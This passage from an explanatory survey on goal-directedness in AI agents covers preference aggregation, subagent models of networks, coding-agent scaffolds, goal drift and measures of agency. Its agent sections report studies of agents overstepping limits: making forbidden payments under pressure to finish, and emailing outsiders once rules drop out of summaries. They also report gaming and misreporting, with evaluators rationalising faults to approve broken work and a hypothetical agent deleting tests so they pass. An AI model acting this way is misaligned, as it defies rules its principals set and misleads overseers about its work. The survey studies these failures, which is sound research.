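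Dietrich illustrates the problem with two gentlemen who are considering a duel. Each believes he has an 85% chance of winning. The first assigns a utility of 1 to winning and −5 to losing, while the second assigns 1 to winning and 0 to losing. Both assign 0 to not fighting.

| | First gentleman wins | Second gentleman wins | Believed chance that the first wins | Expected utility of a duel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
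| First gentleman | 1 | −5 | 85% | 0.10 |
| Second gentleman | 0 | 1 | 15% | 0.85 |
| Average of the two | 0.5 | −2 | 50% | −0.75 |

Both want to fight, but a group that averages their utilities and beliefs would refuse. Their agreement is what Mongin called a spurious unanimity, because it depends on beliefs that cannot both be right. The group can reasonably ignore such an agreement, which suggests that the Pareto condition should not be applied to it.

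Dietrich adds a requirement about learning. The first gentleman might lose either because the second is stronger or because the second has a better weapon. Suppose both gentlemen learn that the second doesn't have a better weapon. If the group averages their old beliefs and then updates the average by the rules of probability, it gives the first gentleman an 83% chance of winning, and the duel has an expected utility of 0.08. If each gentleman updates first and the group then averages their new beliefs, the chance is 72% and the expected utility is −0.19. The group would therefore approve the duel if it averaged before updating and reject it if it averaged afterwards.

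A geometric average avoids this inconsistency. For two members with equal weight, it multiplies their probabilities for each possibility, takes the square root, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Both orders of calculation then give the first gentleman about an 80% chance of winning. Dietrich proves that a group can maximise expected utility and update consistently only if it combines utilities by a weighted sum and beliefs by a weighted geometric average. The proof assumes that the group's preferences change continuously with its members' preferences. It also assumes that when all members have the same beliefs and are indifferent between two options, the group is indifferent too. The proof excludes the case of exactly two possible states of the world.

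### Consistent voters and an inconsistent group

Subagents that give only yes-or-no judgments can produce a different kind of incoherence. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes a court with three judges. By law, the defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
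| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge reasons correctly, but a majority accepts each of the two conditions for liability and a majority also rejects liability. This is possible because only Judge 3 accepts both conditions. The problem, called the discursive dilemma, can also arise over time, as when a political party votes in January to cut taxes, in June to spend more on defence, and in September against any cuts elsewhere.

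List and Pettit prove that the problem goes beyond majority voting. They consider procedures that accept any combination of rational individual judgments, treat all members alike, and treat all propositions alike. If the group has to judge at least two separate propositions and whether both are true, no such procedure can always produce judgments that are complete, consistent and closed under logic (the group accepts whatever follows from the judgments it has already accepted).

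A group can avoid this problem by giving up one of these requirements. It can let one member decide, or it can vote only on the premises and derive the conclusion. Under the second method, the court would find the defendant liable. This method can even commit the group to something that every member rejects. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three employees vote on whether to give up a pay rise for a safety device. Each employee thinks a different one of the three conditions for doing so fails, so every condition still gets a majority and the group approves a sacrifice that nobody supports.

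Majority voting also works if there is an odd number of members and they can be arranged in a row so that, on every proposition, all the supporters are on one side and all the opponents on the other. The majority then always agrees with the middle member, whose judgments are consistent.

A group can also choose to accept only the propositions that nearly all its members accept. With k propositions, requiring a majority of more than (k − 1)/k guarantees consistency. For the court's three questions, this means more than two thirds, so all three judges would have to agree. They don't all agree on any of the questions, so the court would avoid inconsistency by reaching no judgment at all, much as the committee with vetoes does by not acting.

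### Subagents as probability distributions

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, apply geometric averaging to the parts of a single network. They describe an agent by the probability it gives to each outcome, and interpret a high probability as a preference for that outcome. The whole combines its subagents by the formula

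P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ / Z

Here Pᵢ(o) is the probability that subagent i gives to outcome o, the weights βᵢ sum to 1, and Z rescales the results so that they also sum to 1. This matches how many networks produce their outputs. They add up scores for each option and then convert the totals into probabilities, which has the same effect as multiplying probabilities.

Lee and colleagues define a subagent's utility for an outcome as the log of the probability the subagent gives that outcome, because training commonly rewards networks for high log-probabilities. A subagent gains from joining the whole if its average utility is higher when outcomes follow the whole's distribution than when they follow the subagent's own.

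Suppose two subagents both give sausage pizza a probability of 80%. The first gives anchovy 19% and pepperoni 1%, and the second does the reverse. With equal weights, they combine as follows:

| | Sausage | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Average utility for each subagent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First subagent alone | 80% | 19% | 1% | −0.54 |
| Second subagent alone | 80% | 1% | 19% | −0.54 |
| Geometric average | 90.2% | 4.9% | 4.9% | −0.51 |
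| Ordinary average | 80% | 10% | 10% | −0.81 |

Both subagents gain from the geometric average because it favours the outcome they agree on and suppresses outcomes that either considers very unlikely. The ordinary average is worse for both because it gives each subagent's least favoured pizza a 10% chance. Lee and colleagues prove that an ordinary average can never make one subagent better off without making another worse off.

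With only two outcomes, geometric averaging cannot make every subagent better off either. Suppose one subagent gives A a 90% chance and another gives it 60%. The combined probability is about 79%, so the second gains and the first loses. If the second gave A only 20%, both would lose, because the combination would give each one's favourite outcome a lower probability than that subagent does. With three or more outcomes, all subagents can gain, but some sets of subagents are so incompatible that at least one loses whatever positive weights are used.

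These gains do not always extend to the parts within each subagent. The first subagent in the pizza example could itself be an equal combination of two parts, one that gives pepperoni a probability of about 0.1% and another that gives it about 9%. The first part is worse off under the whole system's distribution than under its own, even though the subagent it belongs to is better off.

"Gain" is also defined quite narrowly here. A subagent that assigns sausage an 80% probability would gain the most if the whole produced sausage every time. This measure of gain therefore treats the spread in a subagent's own probabilities as undesirable, even if the spread reflects uncertainty or a liking for variety.

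Lee and colleagues also use the theory to study personas in language models. They prove that if training gives more weight to a helpful persona but keeps the model's overall behaviour almost unchanged, the weight of at least one opposed persona must rise, unless reducing the weights of similar personas compensates. They caution that a persona in this theory is a component of a mathematical description and may not correspond to any identifiable part of a trained network.

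Their results show why this caution is necessary. Any distribution that gives every outcome some probability can be split into any number of different subagents, and in many ways. A system that chooses A half the time and B half the time could consist of one subagent that gives A 90% and another that gives it 10%. The two subagents could also give A 60% and 40%, or 99% and 1%. All three pairs combine to the same behaviour, so an observer can't tell from the system's choices whether its parts are in mild or extreme conflict, or whether it has such parts at all.

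## Agents built around language models

Many parts of an agent built around a language model are ordinary files and programs that an engineer can read, edit or delete, unlike the subagents inside a trained network. These parts belong to the scaffold, the program that calls the model repeatedly and supplies tools, memory, plans and checks. The model only turns input text into more text, and information from one call reaches the next only if the scaffold includes it in the input. Current agents of this kind often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

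### One cycle of a coding agent

An engineer at Anthropic gave an agent a one-sentence request for a program that lets people make retro video games, with a level editor, a character editor and a mode for playing the games. The agent's scaffold used Claude Opus 4.5 in three roles. A planner expanded the request into a specification with 16 features, spread over ten stages. A generator wrote the code, and an evaluator tested it by clicking through the running program in a browser. Before each stage, the generator and the evaluator agreed in writing on the criteria for finishing it, and the third stage had 27 of them.

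For the feature that makes a character move, the cycle might run as follows:

1. The scaffold collects the specification, the agreed criteria and the notes from earlier work, and sends them to the model.
2. The model replies with a request to use a tool, such as an edit to the file that handles the keyboard.
3. The scaffold makes the edit, runs the program and adds the result to the history, including any error message.
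4. The model reads the result and requests another action, until it reports that the feature is finished.
5. The evaluator opens the program, presses an arrow key and checks whether the character moves.
6. If the work fails a criterion, the generator receives a description of the fault and tries again. Otherwise the scaffold goes on to the next feature, or stops if none is left.

The notes matter most when a task takes more than one session. The conference organiser AI Engineer (2026) describes an earlier Anthropic scaffold that kept a progress file and a list of features, each marked as passing or failing its tests. In a new session, the agent could read these files and continue the work.

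The goal is spread over several places:

| Place | What it contains in the game-maker agent |
|---|---|
| Instruction | The one-sentence request |
| Plan | Sixteen features in ten stages |
| Notes | Finished features, known faults and rules to remember |
| Checker | Criteria such as "the character moves when the player presses an arrow key" |
| Stopping rule | Continue until the work meets every criterion |
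| Trained tendencies | What the model does without being told, such as avoiding obvious security risks |

### Changing the plan or the checker

The engineer also gave the request to a single agent without a separate planner or evaluator. Its game looked right, but the characters did not respond to the keyboard, and nothing on the screen showed why. The full scaffold produced a working game, with some rough physics, at more than 20 times the cost. This was one person's judgement of two runs, which differed in plan, checker and amount of computation.

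With a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, the engineer removed parts one at a time. Without the planner, the generator started building immediately and produced a program with fewer features. The evaluator still found faults in the hardest parts of the work, but it only added overhead on tasks the new model could already do reliably. The parts an agent needs to reach its goal therefore depend on the model inside it.

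A bad checker can also change the goal that the whole system pursues. In early runs, the evaluator found real faults, but then generated reasons to treat them as minor and approved the work. A generator paired with such an evaluator will reliably produce programs that get approved but may not work.

What an agent checks may also explain a result in *3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026), which compared four agents that built browser games from written specifications. The agents based on Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra scored almost the same on tests of the games' internal logic, about 60 out of 100. But in blind comparisons by human players, GPT-6 Astra's games had an expected win rate of 69% against an average opponent, and Kimi K3's only 26%. Code analysis and isolated tests, which never display the game, made up 64% of Kimi K3's checks, while almost 90% of GPT-6 Astra's checks involved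 complete builds or live play in a browser. The two agents also differed in other ways, such as how many ready-made 3D models they downloaded, so the checks may not account for the whole gap.

### Changing the notes or the stopping rule

Long tasks produce more text than a model can take in, so scaffolds regularly replace the older history with a summary. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested whether agents still follow their rules after this step. In one task, an agent has a standing rule never to email anyone outside the company, and much later receives a request to do so. Across seven models and nine tasks, no agent broke its rule while the full history was visible, but agents broke their rules 30% of the time after a summary replaced it.

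Losing the rule, rather than the length of the task, seems to cause the violations. GLM-5.1 never broke the rules with a long, unsummarised history. It broke them in 60% of cases when Chen gave it a summary without the rule, and in none when he put the rule back into the same summary.

The model's training can partly make up for rules lost in summaries. Summaries raised violations by 50 percentage points for arbitrary company rules, but by only 6 points for norms that models tend to follow anyway, such as not revealing secrets. Chen used very short summaries, which probably made the losses larger. Rules in the system message, which holds standing instructions that scaffolds usually don't summarize, lost none of their effect.

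Changing the stopping rule can also make an agent break rules, even rules it has just read. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) contains 97 office tasks that an agent can complete only by doing something forbidden. For example, the agent has to make a payment that requires two signatures when it has only one. The best permitted result is to do the rest of the work, stop and report the problem. In half of the runs with a rule, the scaffold told the agent not to stop until the task was completely done, and sent it back to work up to six times if it stopped early. The table shows the average rate at which 12 models broke the rule.

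| Where the agent found the rule | Agent free to stop | Agent told to finish and sent back |
|---|---|---|
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |
| In the user's instruction | 4.7% | 8.5% |

In many of these violations, the agent knew the rule it was breaking. In a sample of 98 runs where pressure to finish led to a violation of a document's rule, the agent had written the rule down first in 87. Half of the additional violations happened before the scaffold had sent the agent back, so the opening instruction to finish was enough to cause them. Models differed widely. Under pressure, GLM 5.3 broke 1% of the rules in documents and gpt-oss-120b broke 90%.

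Where an agent finds a rule affects how much weight the agent gives it. Two versions of a task contained the same rule and the same payment, but agents treated the rule as binding far more often when the user stated it than when it appeared in the company's document.

### Trained tendencies against instructions

An engineer cannot remove a model's trained tendencies by changing the scaffold, but can give the model instructions that go against them. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a rule that favoured one value over another, such as speed over security. Comments in the code contained arguments for the opposite priority. Each agent did 12 programming tasks in a row, and the researchers repeated this ten times.

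When the rule favoured speed and the comments favoured security, GPT-5 mini broke the rule more and more often, and by the ninth task it did so in every run. It rarely broke the rule when the rule favoured security and the comments favoured speed. In another experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 drifted towards privacy and Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from it, so the direction depends on the model.

Some of the comments claimed to be mandatory orders from security or legal staff, so an agent that obeyed them may have been following what looked like a newer instruction rather than a preference of its own. But a general readiness to obey comments would not easily explain why GPT-5 mini followed comments favoring one side so much more than comments favoring the other.

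### Delegation

When the planner divides a request into features for the generator, it acts like the upper level that picks an option, or like one of Dayan and Hinton's managers. But it states its subgoals in ordinary language, so it can set ones that no designer listed in advance, though it can also leave out something important.

Suppose a user asks for a game maker that children can use. A lead agent tells a second agent to build a level editor, and the second agent tells a third to make the editor's failing tests pass. The third agent could do this by removing half of the editor's buttons or by deleting the tests. Each instruction was a sensible step towards carrying out the one before it, but the last one permits results that the user would reject. The user's request constrains the third agent only through what the other two passed on.

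Requirements can disappear quickly. If each handover preserves a requirement with a probability of 90%, the requirement survives three handovers about 73% of the time (0.9³). If the request contains ten such requirements and they get lost independently, all ten survive all three handovers only about 4% of the time.

A scaffold can avoid this by showing every agent the original request, or by checking the final product against it. Both take extra computation, and the first gives agents a lot of text they don't need. Overly detailed instructions can also do harm. The Anthropic engineer told the planner to describe what to build and leave most technical decisions to the generator, because a mistake in a detailed plan would have spread to all the later code.

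Delegation can also make the whole more capable than its parts. In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) argue that a system can gain a kind of agency from interactions between simpler agents, people and the environment. Functional agency, as they define it, requires three abilities: choosing actions that serve an objective, representing how actions lead to outcomes, and adapting when that relationship changes. A thermostat has only the first. They consider a language model weak in the second, because it has learned which responses go with which prompts, not what its actions cause. Tools and other agents can make up for this weakness. For example, a generator that never runs its program may not detect that the character is stuck, but an evaluator can press the key and report what happened.

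This is a theoretical argument, not an experimental result. It may also underrate some models, since researchers have found signs of planning inside them.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) distinguishes between emergent capabilities and emergent goals in groups of AI agents. A group has an emergent capability if it can do something that none of its members can do alone, and an emergent goal if it pursues an outcome that none of its members pursues. Repairing the stuck character might be an emergent capability, but the goal behind it came from the user.

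An emergent goal could develop if an evaluator praised anything new and a generator built whatever earned praise. Their programs would become more elaborate with every round, although neither agent was aiming for that. The Anthropic engineer noticed that designs tended to become more complex over successive rounds, as the generator responded to feedback with more ambitious ideas. This may be only a side effect, but it would look more like a system-level goal if the pair returned to complex designs after someone simplified their work.

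### Goal drift

Goal drift is a gradual departure of an agent from the goal it was given, over the course of a task. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it in a simulated investment firm. They told an agent either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and no stock served both goals. News stories and emails then argued for the other goal, without ever ordering the agent to change. The drift score was

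drift = share invested correctly without pressure − share invested correctly under pressure

An agent that put 80% of its budget into the right stocks when left alone and 60% under pressure scored 0.2. Negative results counted as zero.

The four models, which included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when their goal was profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was low emissions. A firmer instruction, which named the goal as the only one that mattered, greatly reduced the drift. It helped less when agents had to pursue profit temporarily and then return to reducing emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted after 16 rounds of the temporary goal, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly drifted after 64. Agents were more likely to keep stocks that conflicted with their goal than to buy new ones.

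Distance from the instruction in the text does not seem to explain most of the drift, which disappeared when Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with meaningless text of the same length. Agents may also drift because they copy what they have done before. When the researchers replaced an agent's earlier replies with random strings, longer histories led to higher drift scores. Most of the correlations supporting the copying explanation were not statistically significant, so the researchers called the evidence only suggestive. If this explanation is right, the drift resembles a habit formed through repetition, except that it is stored in the agent's history and disappears when someone deletes that history.

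In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with models from 2025. Under the same kind of pressure, all of them showed close to zero drift for 30 rounds, and only the older GPT-4o mini drifted. They then had the newer models take over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini returned to the goal. Drift could therefore spread between agents that take over each other's work. The evidence comes from only ten runs per experiment, and all the models in the takeover test inherited the same history.

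The newest measurements come from Bai and colleagues, who had agents build browser games, a task that typically took several hours and around a thousand model calls. A language model reviewed samples from each agent's log and judged whether each action still served the task. It judged that 100% of GPT-6 Astra's sampled actions did, compared with 99.7% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 96.1% for Kimi K3. Most of Kimi K3's lapses were departures from instructions about how to work, such as starting to write code during the planning stage. The rates were this high even though the agents delegated work, with between 7 and 19 subtasks in a typical build.

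On the largest tasks, the share of GPT-6.1 Sol's actions that followed its original plan fell from 100% to 91% in the last quarter of the work, but all of the sampled actions still served the goal. Most of the departures reflected changes approved after it wrote the plan, so never departing from the plan would have served the goal less well.

These agents faced no pressure to pursue a competing goal, so the results do not show how well they would resist one. Staying on task also did not guarantee success, since the best agent scored only 65 out of 100 on the tests of game logic.

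### Consistent and inconsistent errors

An agent that keeps to its task can still make a different mistake on every attempt. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error is inconsistent in this way, using the formula

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance measures how widely its answers are scattered around that average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error. It is 0% if the model makes the same mistake every time, and 100% if its answers vary but are right on average.

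For programming tasks, an attempt gets 1 for each test that its code passes and 0 for each test that it fails. If a model passes a test with probability p, then

error = 1 − p, bias² = (1 − p)², variance = p(1 − p)

Suppose three models attempt a task with ten tests:

| Model | Result | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Passes each test in 20% of attempts | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 20% |
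| B | Passes each test in 90% of attempts | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |
| C | Always passes nine tests and never the tenth | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0% |

Model B makes far fewer errors than model A, but variance accounts for a much larger share of its error. B's occasional failures move its average answer only slightly away from the correct one, and squaring that small distance makes the bias term even smaller. Models B and C make the same number of errors, but trying again will usually fix B's mistakes and never C's.

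Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about AI safety. They took at least 30 samples per question. Error-incoherence rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

Models reason for longer about hard questions, so difficulty could have caused this pattern. The researchers therefore compared attempts at the same question. Longer attempts were about as accurate as shorter ones, but their errors were much more incoherent. This doesn't prove that long reasoning causes incoherence, because a model may reason for longer when it is already confused. When the researchers allowed models more reasoning, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4, which fits better with confusion causing the longer reasoning.

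Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their errors were more consistent on easy questions but equally or less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate an optimizer step by step. Making these networks larger reduced bias faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the right objective before they could reliably pursue it over many steps.

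Comparisons of error-incoherence between weaker and stronger models need care, because a stronger model can have a higher value while being more consistent in absolute terms. Model B has a variance of 0.09, compared with 0.16 for model A, and its error-incoherence is higher only because its bias is so much lower.

Averaging several answers, known as ensembling, reduces the inconsistent part of the error. With o4-mini, the variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged, while the bias stayed the same. For a model with a squared bias of 0.01 and a variance of 0.09, averaging nine independent answers would reduce the variance to 0.01 and the error-incoherence from 90% to 50%. This works for questions, but an agent cannot average away an action it has already taken, such as sending a payment.

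Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their evidence is too narrow to establish this. They believe the training objectives for their tasks matched what people wanted, and they acknowledge that bias, or consistent error, could dominate where objectives are wrong. The models they tested are also much weaker than current ones.

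Inconsistent errors do not show that a system lacks a goal. A chess beginner wants to win every game but blunders differently in each. An agent might also reach the same unwanted result by a different route each time, and a test that scores the route would count the different routes as variance. Conversely, a system that always turns towards red objects by reflex makes very consistent errors without any plan.

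### Consistent preferences in larger models

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes and found that larger models' choices fit a single utility function better than smaller models' choices did.

This method forces a choice between two options, which can hide gaps in a model's preferences. The committee with vetoes had no preference between mushroom and anchovy, but if it had to name one, an observer might record a preference. The consistency could also come from what models have learned about the outcomes people usually prefer, in which case it need not guide the models' actions.

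In the investment experiments, a model's behaviour can differ from its stated goal. When the temporary goal ended, most of the models tested by Menon and colleagues correctly identified maximising profit as their current goal, but some put their new money into the right stocks while keeping the old ones. In the earlier experiments by Arike and colleagues, however, models that drifted further were also more likely to state the wrong goal, so a model's stated goal is still some evidence of how it behaves.

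The two findings are compatible because one concerns choices between described outcomes and the other concerns errors on tasks. Suppose a model picks the action that serves its preferred outcome 99% of the time. It looks almost perfectly consistent in single choices, but if a task takes 100 steps and any slip ruins it, the model succeeds only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), and its failures occur at different points. A better model that slips once in 1,000 steps succeeds about 90% of the time on the same task, but only 37% of the time on a task with 1,000 steps. Larger models can therefore have more consistent preferences and still fail unpredictably on the longest tasks.

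The calculation assumes that nothing corrects the slips. If a checker catches nine out of ten and the agent repairs those, the first model also succeeds about 90% of the time on the 100-step task. The model's preferences have not changed, but the whole system now reaches the preferred outcome much more reliably.

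## Testing whether behaviour is directed at a goal

Adding a checker to an agent can raise its success rate without changing its preferences, so a success rate alone does not measure how strongly a system pursues a goal. An observer also has to decide which goal to test for, and any record of behaviour is consistent with many goals.

### Why behaviour fits many goals

Any system's behaviour maximises some utility function. If a utility function gives all outcomes the same value, every action is equally good, so whatever a system does maximises it. An observer can also invent a function that gives 1 to exactly the actions the system took and 0 to all others. A useful test has to rule out such empty explanations.

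That still leaves many sensible candidate goals. The network trained on red doors, for example, could be seeking doors or red things. Failure to reach a candidate goal is just as ambiguous, because a mouse that walks past a piece of cheese may not want it or may have a poor sense of smell.

### Agent or device

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two kinds of explanation for the same behaviour. A device reacts to its inputs in a fixed way, while an agent chooses actions that lead to a goal. The observer works out how probable each explanation makes the observed actions and then applies Bayes' rule:

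P(agent | actions) = A / (A + D)

Here A is the average probability of the actions across a list of possible goals, and D is their average probability across a set of possible devices. The formula assumes that the observer initially considers agents and devices equally likely.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves through a grid containing four coloured balloons. An agent could have any of the balloons as its goal and could make mistakes on the way. A device could react only to its own last move and the contents of the square in front of it. Each score in the table is the negative natural logarithm of a probability, so a lower score means a better explanation.

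| Path of the triangle | Device score | Agent score |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Heads for one balloon, then goes to another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Makes 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 |

For the straight path, the difference of about 6.9 means that the agent explanation made the moves roughly 940 times as probable as the device explanation did, which gives a 99.9% probability that the triangle is an agent. For the random path, the probability that the triangle is a device was only 92%, because neither explanation predicted the moves well.

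The method tolerates some lack of skill. It still attributes the clumsy 66-step route to an agent, because simple reactions would rarely lead to a balloon that is so hard to reach. It can also allow for changes of goal, but only if the observer includes that option. Without it, the agent score for the fourth path rises to 92.1, and the method favours the device explanation instead.

The result depends on which goals and device explanations the observer includes. When the triangle followed the walls, the test strongly favoured the device explanation, but "avoid walls" was not among the four goals included. Orseau and colleagues consider the thermostat a borderline case because the rule "heat when it is too cold" and the goal "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

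A system can have a high probability of being an agent without planning. Orseau and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's network for suggesting moves. It plays Go at a high level without any search, so it is a heuristic. But a mechanical description of it would be mostly a huge list of weights, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts its moves well.

### Predicting better than chance

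MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It measures how much better than chance an observer can predict a system's actions by assuming that the system pursues a given utility function with some level of competence. For a single choice, the predicted probability of an action a is

p(a) = exp(β × U(a)) / Σ exp(β × U(a′))

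where U(a) is the expected utility of the action and the sum runs over all the available actions. The number β stands for competence. At β = 0 the system picks at random, and the higher β is, the more reliably it picks the best action. Among all the policies that achieve a certain expected utility, this one is the most random, so it adds no further assumptions about how the system behaves.

With n available actions, the score is

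MEG = maximum over β of the average of [ln p(a) − ln(1/n)]

where the average covers the actions that the system really takes.

Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right and moves towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it has a utility of −1. The best prediction also gives the cheese side a probability of 80%, so

exp(β) / (exp(β) + exp(−β)) = 0.8

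which gives β = ln 2, or about 0.69. The average logarithm of the predicted probabilities is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. A coin toss would give ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse scores −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0.

A constant utility function also scores 0. It gives every action the same probability at any level of competence, so it is compatible with any behaviour but doesn't help predict it. A function invented to reward exactly what the system did is a harder problem because it predicts perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring utility over outcomes, such as who has the cheese, rather than actions. For the same reason, they consider it uninformative to measure how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes.

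A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, with a negative β. This makes some sense, since a chess player who loses on purpose against a weak opponent has to understand the game. MacDermott and colleagues point out that giving the score a minus sign when results are worse than chance would distinguish the two mice.

When the goal is unknown, the observer can search a class of utility functions for the one with the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues tried this on a grid where an agent has to reach a target without falling off a cliff. As they enlarged the target from one square to four, the score for the official reward fell, because reaching an easier target is weaker evidence that the agent did so on purpose. The score for the best-fitting function stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest target squares, and a function that rewarded only those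 squares predicted its path better than the official reward did. The best-fitting goal can therefore be narrower than the one that produced the behaviour.

MEG does not separate how much a system wants a goal from how skilled it is at reaching it. The mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19 whether it wants the cheese badly but has a poor sense of smell, or is only mildly interested but has a good one.

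### Effort relative to ability

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to remove the effect of skill by comparing what a model achieves with what it could achieve:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result within its abilities − random result)

Suppose the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two of five blocks, and random choices give 15 cm on average. One model measures blocks well enough to reach 17 cm but reaches only 16 cm. It achieves half of its possible improvement over random choice, so it scores 1/2. Another model measures badly and could reach 16 cm at best. It does reach 16 cm, so it scores 1, although the two towers are equally tall.

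Everitt and colleagues used blocks between 5 and 10 cm high in a simulated world. A model could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a typical error of 10%, so it had to measure several times to get an accurate height. They gave models four tasks:

| Task | What the model had to do |
|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest two-block tower |
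| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers of nearly equal height |
| Plan and execute | Build those two towers, while 20% of moves went wrong at random and excerpts from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted |
| Combined | Build the two towers without knowing the heights in advance |

To estimate a model's ability, the researchers tested each skill separately. For example, they asked the model only to find the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then simulated the towers that a model with such errors would build if it always chose the blocks it estimated to be tallest.

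The tests covered eight models in March and April 2025, with 30 runs per setting. Most did not use their abilities fully. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but seemed to fall slightly short on information gathering and the combined task. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was only one step in a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built poor towers anyway.

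The scores differed from plain performance. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a tower arrangement that someone else had chosen, but no better than the other models when they had to choose and build it themselves, so they scored lower. The ranking of the models was roughly the same across the four tasks and mostly matched how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. This suggests the score reflects a fairly stable property of a model, at least in tasks with blocks. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers a little, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

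The method assumes that a model tries hard on the small tests. If the first model in the tower example were careless there too, it would appear able to build a tower of only 16 cm, and it would get a perfect score for doing so. The method also needs tasks that divide neatly into parts. The score measures only how fully a model pursues the goal in its instructions. Developers often train models to keep their answers short, so a model that gets a low score because it stops measuring early may be pursuing brevity instead of accuracy. All eight models are much weaker than current ones, so their scores are out of date.

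### A useless key

An experimenter can also change the task so that a goal and a competing explanation predict different actions. The devaluation test does this by spoiling the food. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a key that opens nothing.

One study examined GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model with public weights, as it moved through grids towards a goal square. The model received the whole grid as text and chose one step at a time. The grids were 7 to 15 squares on each side and ranged from open floors to mazes. For each combination of size and wall density, the researchers generated ten grids and ran the model ten times on each.

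On average, 97% of the model's moves were optimal on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest. All of its moves were optimal on open floors, compared with 67% in full mazes. This pattern alone could mean that the model tries to reach the goal and finds big mazes difficult, or that it follows rules such as "go right, then down" that happen to work in simple grids.

To check for such rules, Arghal and colleagues reflected grids, rotated them by 90 degrees, swapped rows with columns, and exchanged the start and the goal, all of which keep a grid equally difficult. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to any of their measures. A rule such as "go right, then down" should have failed on many of the changed grids.

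The key experiments used three kinds of grid:

| Grid | What the goal requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A locked door blocks the way | Fetch the key, then open the door | Reached the goal in 100% of runs |
| Key but no door | Ignore the key | Reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, collected the key in 17% |
| Two equally short paths, with a useless key on one | Take either path | Collected the key in 67.3% of runs |

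In the grid with the door, a model that only pursues the goal and one that also has a rule such as "pick up keys" both fetch the key, so the success rate cannot distinguish them. When the door is gone, only the rule would lead a model to the key. The model ignored the key in 83% of these runs, so its behaviour mainly followed the goal. But 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key, which is a consistent mistake rather than the scattered kind that raises error-incoherence. Only about 3% of its moves were non-optimal, though, and some of those would have gone towards the key by accident.

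When two paths to the goal are equally good, even a weak attraction to keys can determine which one the model takes. A model unaffected by the key, and with no other reason to prefer a path, would take the key's path about half the time. The model reached the goal 75.5% of the time on matching grids without a key and 71.4% of the time with one, but with about a hundred pairs of runs, this difference could easily be due to chance.

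Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model's attraction to the key comes from training, because keys usually mean progress in games. The model's instructions also explained what keys and doors do, which may have made the key seem important. In either case, the model seems to pursue its goal while also being influenced by the key. This influence is weaker than the goal and matters most when the goal leaves a choice open. The experiments do not show whether it is a rule or a separate, small goal. Testing the model with a key that it could reach only by first moving away from it would help to distinguish the two.

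### What the model's activity contains

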